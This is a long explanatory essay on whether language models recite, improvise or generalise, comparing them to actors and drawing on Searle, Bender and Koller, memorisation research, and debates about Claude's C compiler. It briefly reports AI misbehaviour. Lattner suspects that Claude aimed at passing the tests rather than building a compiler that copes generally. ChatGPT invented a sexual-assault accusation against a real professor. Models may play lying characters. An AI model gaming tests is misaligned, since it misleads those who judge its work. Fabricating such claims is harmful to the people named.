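# The actor analogy for language models: memorised lines, learned patterns and generalisation

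## What the comparison with an actor says, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions, reason and take actions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and write fluently on almost any subject. People trying to explain this fluency often compare them to an actor. In one common version, the actor speaks convincingly in a language they do not know.

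The Japanese actor Eiji Okada knew no French when he played the male lead in the film *Hiroshima Mon Amour*, a part with a lot of French dialogue. According to Tropedia's *Faux Fluency*, a fan-written list of such performances, he memorised his lines from tapes, and on screen the words flow well and the accent is not heavy. But TV Tropes, a similar site, notes that actors who sound out lines they do not understand tend to get the intonation wrong, and that their timing and gestures can look stiff.

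Suppose that in the middle of a take the actress opposite Okada drops the script and asks him, in French, whether he has eaten. He can repeat a line he knows, or guess from her tone and nod, but he cannot answer the question. A viewer who had taken him for a French speaker during an hour of scripted dialogue would now see that he isn't one. People who apply the case to language models mean that fluent output is weak evidence of ability, because a model may sound right only by repeating text it has stored. To find out, they would test it with questions it has no stored answer to.

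No single person seems to have originated this version. One early and clear statement is *The Chinese Book*, a blog post by Ken Baeza from March 2023. Baeza imagines a circle of people taking turns to read aloud from a Chinese novel. One of them knows no Chinese but has learned his paragraphs by sound in advance, and nobody listening can tell. Baeza argues that ChatGPT does the very same thing. He then asks whether it has memorised every possible conversation, and answers "Not quite", because it works out each next word statistically. This concession weakens the argument more than Baeza acknowledges. The reader in the circle would give himself away on a paragraph he had not prepared, but a program that composes its words as it goes does not have that weakness. The program may still not understand Chinese, but the comparison with memorised paragraphs no longer shows that it doesn't.

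### The reciter, the improviser and the actress

Baeza's reader and Okada are reciters. The view behind both, which may be called the recitation view, is that a model reproduces stored language, whole or in fragments, without understanding it.

Other writers compare language models to improvising actors. Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in a 2023 essay for TIME that people think of chatbots as "improv machines", which treat the conversation so far as a scene and continue it in a way that fits, whether or not the result is true. On the improvisation view, a model produces new text from learned patterns but fails where those patterns don't apply.

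The third comparison is with an actress and concerns her motives. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this does not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They argue that a model can likewise produce angry or kindly text without being angry or kind. They chose "actress" because "actor" can also mean anything that takes actions.

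These comparisons lead to different expectations. Suppose a user invents a disease, lists its symptoms, and asks a model for a letter from a kind doctor to a patient who has it. Someone who holds the recitation view should expect stock phrases, or a letter that drifts into describing a real disease. Someone who holds the improvisation view should expect a fluent letter that stays on the subject, sensible where the invented disease resembles real ones and unreliable elsewhere. A flawless letter would be consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since they claim that its kindness is no evidence of what the model would do in other circumstances.

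Another position, the rule-learning view, is that training can give a model general procedures that work on unseen cases. Such a model would be like an actor who had worked through so many French scripts that he had learned French. This view competes with the recitation and improvisation views, because all three concern ability, but not with the actress comparison, which assumes considerable ability.

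### How developers train a language model

Whether a model has anything like a script depends on how it learned to write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, divides a model's development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then run pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

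In pre-training the model's task is always to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. An explanatory script in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) uses the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the". Given these words, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Suppose the original text continued with "beach". The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "beach" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Over a passage of T tokens the average penalty is

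$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network, so that the penalty falls a little, and moves on to more text. To write a longer reply, the finished model adds its chosen token to the input and predicts again.

This procedure does not require the model to store the text. Storing a passage lowers the penalty on it, but so does learning a pattern that makes it less surprising. A model can also store only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers), based on small models trained on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. The paper mentions a recent model with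 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the same rate holds at that size, the model could store roughly one bit for every 500 tokens it saw, which is enough to memorise some passages but not all of its training text.

Post-training follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

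Training with an automatic check is not much like reciting lines, because nobody supplies a text to imitate. It is closer to a rehearsal in which the director says only whether the scene worked. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, developers trained early models such as GPT-2 purely to predict text, and only later models received these further kinds of training. So the claim that a model "only predicts the next word" describes GPT-2 fairly well but leaves out a good part of how developers make current models.

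Developers measure the result with test data, meaning questions they keep out of the training data. If test questions or their answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them.

### Memorisation, generalisation and out of distribution

Memorisation means storing particular training examples so that the model can reproduce them, or can answer them correctly only because it saw them. The simplest test checks for exact copying. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes splitting a training text in two, giving the model the beginning, and checking whether it produces the rest word for word. For example, a model passes if it is given the first line of a nursery rhyme and produces the remaining lines. Models often learn a fact from a document without being able to reproduce any of its sentences, and this test misses such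 cases.

Exact reproduction is not conclusive either. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data included the question "What is 2^100?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that prints those digits may have stored them, or may have worked them out. What matters is whether it would have got the answer anyway. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition by Zhang and colleagues that captures this directly:

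$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[L(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here A is the training procedure, S is a random portion of the data that contains the example x, S′ is a portion that does not, and L is the trained model's accuracy on x. The score is the average accuracy of models that saw the example minus the average accuracy of models that did not. If models that saw an obscure trivia question answer it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the others 15 per cent, the score is 0.75 and most of the success is memorisation. For "What is 7 plus 5?" both figures might be close to 100 per cent and the score close to zero, even though the question is surely in the training data.

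The drawback is that this method requires training many models, which is too expensive at the largest sizes. Morris and colleagues instead compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the model under study gives it 1 in 4, the second probability is 256 times the first. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, they count 8 bits of memorisation. If the model under study gives the sentence no higher a probability than the reference model does, they count none. The result depends on the choice of reference model, which only roughly approximates what a model could know without having seen the sentence.

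Generalisation means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. A model that adds 48,213 and 7,969 correctly, when that sum appears nowhere in its training data, has generalised. The same model can also recite thousands of nursery rhymes from memory, so asking whether a model memorises or generalises is not much use without naming the task. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that some memorisation may even be a prerequisite for generalising well.

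A new case can still be very similar to the training data. The training distribution is the range of text and tasks, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as content, combination, length or rules. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The training data of a model trained from scratch on these stories therefore contains essentially no typos. The paper controls how far the text departs from that data by putting one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. A new TinyStories story with correct spelling would be a new case for this model, but it would not be out of distribution.

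The label is harder to apply to a commercial model because developers rarely let outsiders see the full mixture of training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists many ways a task can depart from that mixture, including new dialects, new laws, unfamiliar software tools and much longer documents. The words "in some stated respect" are needed because a contract under a new law may be out of distribution in its content but ordinary in its grammar.

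### Copying, coping and understanding

The story of the actor who knows no French combines three questions about a model: whether it copies, whether it copes with new cases, and whether it understands. These look like one question in Okada's case because he copies, cannot cope with new cases and does not understand, but other cases show that they are separate.

Ludwig Wittgenstein worked through several in his discussion of reading in the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in the mid-1930s. He imagines a man who pretends to read Cyrillic script by learning one Russian sentence by heart and saying it while he looks at the page. Like Okada, this man has only memorised his words. Wittgenstein also imagines a man who has learned how each Cyrillic letter sounds and spells out whatever text he gets. This second man can read any new page without understanding a word of it, since reading in Wittgenstein's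 sense is only turning script into sound. Wittgenstein draws the same contrast between a musical box, which plays the tunes its maker built into it, and a pianola, a piano that works from perforated paper rolls. The pianola will play any roll of the right kind, though nobody would say it understands music.

Someone can copy words and still understand them, as a Russian does when reciting a Pushkin poem from memory. Someone can also understand more than they can cope with, like a traveller who follows most of what people say to her in French but can't reply. Wittgenstein adds that there is a continuous series of cases between knowing a text by heart and spelling out every letter, in which readers guess from context or half remember. Much of what a language model writes probably falls somewhere in that series.

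If a model gets sums right only when they were in its training data, it is copying. If it also gets unseen sums right, the recitation view is wrong about addition, but whether the model understands numbers is still open. Some people would say that understanding numbers could not require more than reliable success on new sums. Others would want to know what internal steps the model uses to reach the answer, or whether it connects numbers to anything that can be counted.

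Murray Shanahan makes a version of this last demand in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). People learn language among other speakers, in a world they share with them. When a user asks a model about Tolkien's novels, Shanahan argues, the user is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. His argument is about understanding, so it would hold even if every answer were correct and none were copied. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose interview remarks appear in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026), cares more about how well models cope with unfamiliar tasks. He considers the difference between being intelligent and pretending to be "entirely unimportant" as long as the pretence works, but he says it fails on such tasks. An experiment with new tasks could prove him wrong.

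## The view that models recite language they do not understand

The best-known argument that a machine could use language well without understanding it dates from 1980. Its original target was a program, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, a detail not stated in the story. The program relied on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

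In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle set out to show that a computer program could answer questions about a story without understanding it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. Rules in English tell him how to match the symbols by shape alone and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

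The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises Searle's reasoning as follows. If running the right program produces an understanding of Chinese, anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run the program and still not understand Chinese, so running a program does not produce understanding.

Searle in his room resembles Okada, the actor who knows no French, except that Searle can answer new questions. If someone pushes a card under the door asking in Chinese whether he has eaten, he looks up the shapes, follows the rules and returns a sensible reply. Okada could not have answered that question in French, because he had only learned lines. Searle's argument depends on his answering new questions well, since nobody would be tempted to think that the room understood Chinese if he could only hand back prepared answers. He argues that the room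 lacks understanding, and accepting this does not by itself give a reason to expect a language model to fail at generalisation.

Many critics agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese but deny that this settles the matter. According to the systems reply, he is one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands. In response, Searle imagines the man memorising all of it, doing the calculations in his head and working outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still does not know which Chinese word means hamburger. He looks even more like an actor in this version, though he has memorised rules for producing lines rather than the lines themselves.

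Searle's answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing inside him does. In an objection collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland compares the case to catching a cricket ball, when parts of the brain solve equations that the catcher may know nothing about. David Cole asks whose answers the room gives. If the question on the card is what Searle had for breakfast, the reply will be fluent and suitable, but it will not describe his breakfast, because he does not know what the question was. Cole infers that any understanding the program creates would belong to somebody other than Searle, so Searle's own ignorance does not show that there is none. This is a good objection, but it leaves open whether the system understands. Searle complains that his critics credit the system with understanding just because its answers are right, when the dispute is about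 whether right answers are enough.

### Learning a language from text alone

Searle took it for granted that somebody could write the rule book. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller ask what a machine could learn from text, and argue that it could not learn meaning. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation,

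$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could use it to communicate. Understanding means getting from e to i. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed, and a host who gets up and closes it has found the right i. Bender and Koller argue that a learner who only ever sees the expressions cannot work out the intentions, because these concern things outside language.

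They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well, and the octopus can probably write new sentences of the kind B used to send. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus does not know what sticks or bears are and has nothing useful to send.

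Bender and Koller therefore predict a failure that A could notice, while Searle predicts none. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot of 2026 gives sensible advice, but that alone does not refute them, since the web is full of advice about bears and the octopus had overheard none. They foresaw the objection that more text might be enough, and replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. That would follow if memorising pairs were the only way to answer well without knowing what the words mean, but their own octopus also notices which words occur in similar places and writes sentences that B never sent.

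Bender later set the problem in a library. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), a reader who knows no Thai sits in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. The reader might notice that certain strings appear very often and guess that they are small grammatical words. They might also look for a book that is obviously a translation of one they know well. Bender argues that the only strategies that work bring in information from outside the Thai text.

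The library is a better analogy for a language model than the cable because it holds much more text. Most people can tell that they would not learn to understand that text, but they are imagining a human reader, who could never count which words occur near which others across millions of pages. Such counts may carry information about the world, because the people who wrote the pages were mostly describing it.

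There is some evidence that models do understand language they produce. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a study of models that had seen only text, in which the models' internal representations of colour words matched the way people perceive the colours. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written out as text. GPT-3 could then handle direction words that were not among the examples, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, because scrambling the words should have made no difference if it had only been attaching arbitrary labels.

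Bender and Koller can accept such results, because they grant that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Van Duijn and colleagues also report the view of Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who think that meaning consists mostly of the relations between concepts. For example, nobody has seen a quark, and people learn what the word means largely from its connections with other ideas. About half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

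It is hard to see what performance could settle whether models understand language. When Bender and Koller wrote, researchers had started to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any matched sentences. Bender and Koller admitted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who draws that lesson from every success never has to give up the argument, but is no longer using it to predict what models can do.

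They also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They concede that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with pictures. It might also learn some from the test cases programmers write for their code, which list inputs and correct outputs, if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Many current models receive images, and developers train them with automatic checks on whether code works. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". They know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents such words. The feedback mostly reaches the model as more text. Searle's argument is meant to cover every program, so none of these additions would change his conclusion.

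### Stitching and reciting

The phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means governed by probabilities, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper also discusses the biases that models pick up from web text and the harm that follows when people trust fluent output. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

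"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how those forms tend to combine and without any reference to meaning. The paper argues that the text seems coherent because readers cannot help imagining a writer who meant something by it. It also cites tests in which models lost their apparent understanding once researchers removed misleading clues. Bender and Koller describe one such test of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that had done surprisingly well at judging arguments. When researchers added versions of the test items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to chance. This is good evidence that a high score can come from shallow clues, although BERT was much weaker than current models.

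The claim that models stitch together pieces of text is a more serious criticism if the pieces are long. Everyone who writes English reuses single words, but reusing whole paragraphs is plagiarism. Researchers can measure how much models copy, so this part of the view is easier to check than any claim about meaning.

Of these cases, Ken Baeza's in *The Chinese Book* is the closest to the actor, since his reader has learned finished paragraphs by sound and has nothing else to rely on. This reader would fail on the next unprepared page, and the octopus fails when the bear appears, but Searle's man does not fail at all. Baeza concedes that ChatGPT has not memorised every conversation, but adds that "you could think about it that way". Taken literally, that would make ChatGPT the machine that the philosopher Ned Block once imagined, with a stored reply for every conversation.

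Baeza's second argument does not depend on the memorised paragraphs. He thinks that people learn a language by grasping abstract ideas that explain its grammar, and that ChatGPT has only statistics from earlier samples. It is doubtful that people learn this way, since most English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" does not, but few could explain why.

### How Bender argues now

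In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender repeated her argument that the only input to language models is form. Bender (2025) also rejects comparisons with children, who learn to speak among people who respond to them. Bender and Koller (2020) mention Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it. In a 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, which AInauten summarised in *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender said that she never meant the phrase "stochastic parrots" as an insult and that it refers only to language models that generate text, not to all AI.

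The 2026 lecture puts more weight on what people do with text, under the heading "The meaning is not in the text". In one example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks the umbrella is a good idea, and B objects, "I didn't say that." A can work out what "yes" means here from vocabulary and grammar, but A and B have to settle between them what B has committed to and what A may conclude from it. If people make meaning together, better output from a model could never show that the model means anything by it.

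This position is consistent, but models are fairly good at this kind of inference. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models often recognise, for example, that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be much admired. Another objection is that historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktales and ruins that never had a single author with a clear purpose, as *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay on models and historical research, points out. Bender could agree that people learn a lot from ruins and still deny that ruins understand anything.

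### How actors learn their lines

The comparison with an actor also depends on how actors learn their lines, and most do not learn them as Okada did. Helga Noice, a cognitive psychologist, and Tony Noice, an actor, director and researcher, studied this for nearly two decades. Actors seldom learn a part by rote, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *'To be or, or … um … line!'*, and often do not consciously try to memorise it at all. They divide the script into a series of intentions and work out what the character wants at each moment, and they learn the words in the process. The Noices quote Michael Caine's advice on finding the next line: "You take it off the other actor's face."

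The method also seems to help people who are not actors. Students who imagined explaining material to somebody who needed it remembered more than students who learned it by rote.

Movement also affects how well actors remember their lines. Jess Love's *Much Ado About Acting*, in The American Scholar, describes two experiments that the Noices and a collaborator ran with the six-member cast of *The Dining Room*, five months after the play closed. In one, the actors heard a line and had to supply the next. They kept still during the test, but did better on lines they had originally spoken while moving. In the other, they reconstructed whole scenes and recalled 59 per cent of the dialogue word for word when they could walk about, against 46 per cent when seated. Six actors are a small sample, but the results fit the Noices' broader finding that actors remember words through what their characters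 are doing and why.

An actor who forgets a line in her own language can often say something close to it, because she knows what her character wants. Okada could not do this in French, because he could not read his lines for meaning. If a language model recited as most actors do, it would be working from the meaning of its lines, which is what people who make the comparison want to deny.

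## The view that models improvise from learned patterns and fail on unfamiliar ground

Helen Toner's essay in TIME compared chatbots to "improv machines" to explain why they invent facts. An actor in an improvised show has no lines to learn. She takes a setting from the audience and answers the other actors with whatever suits the scene. If she suddenly has to recite somebody's biography or give sources for a scientific claim, she will put in every true detail she can remember and make up the rest in the same style. Chatbots make the same sort of mistake, such as citing a fake study by a real author. When someone asked ChatGPT for a list of legal scholars accused of sexual assault, it included a law professor and made up the accusation. This is hard to explain if models recite whole passages, because there was no such accusation to copy.

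Toner preferred "machine" to "actor" because no person is playing the part. A human improviser can break character and say what she thinks, but when a user begs a chatbot to do the same, it takes on another part, that of a chatbot confiding in a human. Toner advises using chatbots where the result stands on its own, like a poem, or where the user can check it. Tom Stafford, in *"Yes, and" mode*, similarly distinguishes a name for a netball team, which only has to sound good, from code that checks whether a driverless car is about to hit something.

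None of this limits how good an improviser can get, so the claim that improvisation fails on unfamiliar ground needs a separate argument. Toner wondered whether a machine that could improvise a scene about theoretical physics without making a physicist cringe might also come up with new theories. She also warned that the comparison might stop being useful as developers changed the models.

### Twenty questions without an object

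Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a more detailed account of the improviser. They focus mainly on the base model, which has been through pre-training but not reinforcement learning. To turn one into a chatbot, developers can place hidden text before the user's first message that describes a helpful assistant and gives a sample of its conversation. The model then continues the text, and a likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next. If the user asks for the capital of France, answering "Paris" keeps the assistant in character.

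Shanahan and his co-authors use the same account to distinguish three kinds of false statement. In the first, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may tell a user that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. They compare this to playing an honest, well-informed person who is still living in 2018. In the second, the model plays a character who lies. In the third, it makes things up, which they think comes naturally to a model without further training. Toner's improviser illustrates only the third kind. Repeating the question several times should help a user tell the first kind from the third, since the model will probably keep naming France, while an invented citation will probably change.

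An actor in a scripted play usually studies her character in advance. On this account, a chatbot starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user tells the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Suppose the user learns that the object is not alive, would fit in a car, makes music and has strings, and then gives up. The model's answer is a violin. When the user regenerates that reply, the answer is a guitar.

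This can happen because the program usually draws the next word at random, using the model's probabilities. At the end of this game the model might give "violin" a probability of 0.6, "guitar" 0.3 and "banjo" 0.1. A person who had picked a violin at the start would say "violin" in every replay. If the object changes, the model had not settled on one and had only kept its answers consistent with each other. If the answer is always "violin", the test doesn't show whether the model chose it early on or whether a violin is just the most obvious object that fits.

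The lack of commitment is also easy to fix. Shanahan and his co-authors mention in a footnote that the model could write down an object in notes that the user does not see. Many current models could do this in the chain of thought they write before they reply.

We learn less about skill from the game. To avoid contradicting itself, the model has to know which objects have strings and which would fit in a car, and take account of every earlier answer. Doing that for twenty questions without ever choosing an object would be harder than playing the ordinary way. Some novelists begin a murder mystery before they have decided who did it, and readers may never notice. A sum has only one right answer, so a model could get every sum right without having fixed on the answer in advance.

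### Howard's argument from curve fitting

Jeremy Howard argued that models' improvisation has a limit on a March 2026 podcast, whose transcript is titled *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*. He still thinks that models do more than copy. He trained an early language model on Wikipedia because he expected that predicting text well would force a network to form abstractions. To predict the name of the US president who vetoed something in 1956, for example, it helps to know that there are presidents, and therefore leaders, and therefore groups of people. He also says that models now type about 90 per cent of his code.

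Howard distinguishes two kinds of creativity. He says models are good at combining things they have learned in new ways, and the enormous amount of text they learn from allows a vast number of combinations. But he says they are bad at moving outside the training distribution. In his research and development work, he sees a model go from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid" several times a day. He takes this to mean that the conversation has left the training data and the model can no longer pretend to understand, so he gives up on the conversation.

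His explanation is that training a model amounts to fitting a curve to data, in a great many dimensions. A fitted curve can follow the data closely and still shoot off in a wild direction where the data ends. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour, and someone counts 1, 2, 4 and 8 thousand bacteria after 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours. The following curve passes exactly through all four points:

$$p(t)=1+t+\frac{t(t-1)}{2}+\frac{t(t-1)(t-2)}{6}$$

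After an hour and a half, the curve gives 2.81 thousand, close to the true figure of 2.83 thousand. After ten hours, it gives 176 thousand, but the true figure is 1,024 thousand. Someone who checked the curve only between the measurements would miss this error.

But a person who noticed the doubling would get the ten-hour figure right from the same four counts. Howard's argument therefore depends on training giving a network something like the curve above rather than the doubling rule. Proponents of the rule-learning view dispute this, and the answer may well differ from task to task. Howard's claim is also less absolute than his picture suggests. He says that a model can go outside its data but will not do it well, and that nobody yet knows how far recombination can take it.

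The picture also has only one dimension, so it is obvious where the data ends. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a reader discussing the interview objects that in a space with very many dimensions everything is extrapolation. Any new contract or computer program differs from all the old ones in some respect.

### The C compiler

Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that turns code people can read into instructions a processor can carry out. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced about 100,000 lines of code in another language, Rust. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for three kinds of processor, although for one of them it relied on GCC, an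 established compiler, for one stage. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard collections. Carlini called it a "clean-room" implementation because Claude had no internet access while it worked.

Howard thinks this label is a mistake. Claude could not look up existing compilers, but their code had been in its training data many times over. Howard calls turning them into Rust "a style transfer problem". He reports a conversation with Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the basis of many modern compilers. According to Howard, Claude's compiler repeats an LLVM design choice that Lattner now regards as an error and that nobody else has made. The shared error is good evidence that Claude's compiler derives from LLVM.

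Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, partly agrees. He writes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and he finds nothing novel in the design. He thinks several of the compiler's flaws suggest that Claude worked towards passing the tests, and he doubts that the compiler would cope well with programs unlike those in the tests. But he calls the compiler a milestone because Claude kept the structure of a large system coherent. He thinks it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for drawing on earlier ones, since he learned from GCC himself.

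Translation cannot be the full explanation, though. The podcast's host, Tim Scarfe, pointed out that the agents could run tests after each change and correct themselves. Howard replied that they did not need to, because they already knew how to pass. Carlini's account makes this hard to believe, because the agents needed so much help. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the working environment. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bugs until he let them compile most of the files with GCC, so that they could find which of the files built with their own compiler were at fault.

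The programmer antirez raises a different objection. He argues that the agents failed to produce a reliable assembler, the part that turns written instructions into the processor's numerical codes, even though this work is mechanical and should be the easiest part for anyone with stored examples. Carlini reports that the assembler was among the last things the agents started, which weakens the objection.

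Antirez also ran an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One session collected documentation on the Z80, an old processor, and a fresh session without internet access then wrote a program that imitates the chip. The program took 20 to 30 minutes to write, ran to about 1,200 lines and passed two demanding tests. Claude added the instructions in groups and fixed bugs as it went, much as a human programmer would. Antirez then told new sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, that the code was probably stolen. They searched the major Z80 programs and found no evidence of copying. AI agents are not ideal judges of copying, but the result is still evidence against the recitation view. It is only weak evidence against Howard's view, because he expects models to write new code for familiar kinds of program, and a Z80 imitation is one of them.

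Howard said something similar about mathematics. Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, and by early 2026 models had solved some of them. Howard, who knows mathematics less well than computing, had heard from mathematicians that the models did this by combining closely related results that people had already found. He concluded that the solutions were "not sparks of insight". He said this before AI systems proved far harder results later that year.

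### Pieces that do not join up

Other critics see the weakness in how models combine familiar things. *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a model's knowledge to a bag of photographs, each showing a small piece of a world map that has been lost. A person would try to fit the pieces back together. According to the post, a model keeps them loose and can join three or four to answer a question. It would never look at the whole and suspect that the continents had moved, or notice that the pieces could not all belong to one map.

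The post's evidence comes from mathematical proofs in which a model defines a symbol one way and later uses it in another. A reader of the post gave an example in which a model used the phrase "countable sequence" without saying whether the sequence's length or its values were countable. The model then wrote a page-long proof in which each half was fine by itself, but the whole worked only because the meaning switched halfway through.

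Unlike Howard's curve, which fails far from the data, the bag of map pieces can fail in the middle of a familiar subject if the answer depends on enough pieces at once. This difference matters for testing. Another reader proposed mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same letters and asking a model to separate the proofs. A model with only local knowledge should do badly.

The compiler is mixed evidence on this point. It compiled Linux, which required its many parts to be consistent with one another, but Carlini found that towards the end new features often broke old ones. The post's author presents the picture as an intuition and concedes that larger models put together larger consistent chunks.

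Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence, thinks models' failures on unfamiliar ground stem from how they learn. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then on variations of those problems.

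Sutskever uses the comparison to explain why models do well on hard tests and then fail at something simple. For instance, when a user points out a bug, the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second. When the user points out the second, the model brings back the first. Sutskever suspects that developers, without quite intending to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He also says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain people's ability at them, so he infers that people have a better way of learning.

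The first student may still win every competition, and a model given enough practice in enough subjects could be useful in all of them. Its developers might then add the right kind of practice, so that a new version succeeds where the old one failed. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model had become better at generalising.

### People and missing context

People also do badly on unfamiliar problems. One reader replied to the map post that millions of people have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift. Another had played a video game for dozens of hours while holding two contradictory beliefs about the value of food and industry. A third observed that users often restart conversations with a model, which exposes its weaknesses. A person who had the same debate a hundred times without remembering the earlier rounds would also look shallow.

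Recombination is also a large part of how people invent things. In the discussion of Howard's interview, one reader suggests that solving a hard problem usually means combining three to five ideas. When most of these are already well known, several groups find the solution at almost the same time. This weakens the contrast between people who create and models that recombine, but does not remove it. Another reader points out that people went from nothing to science and microchips without anybody supplying new training data. The reader would call this "building", a higher standard than most individual people could meet.

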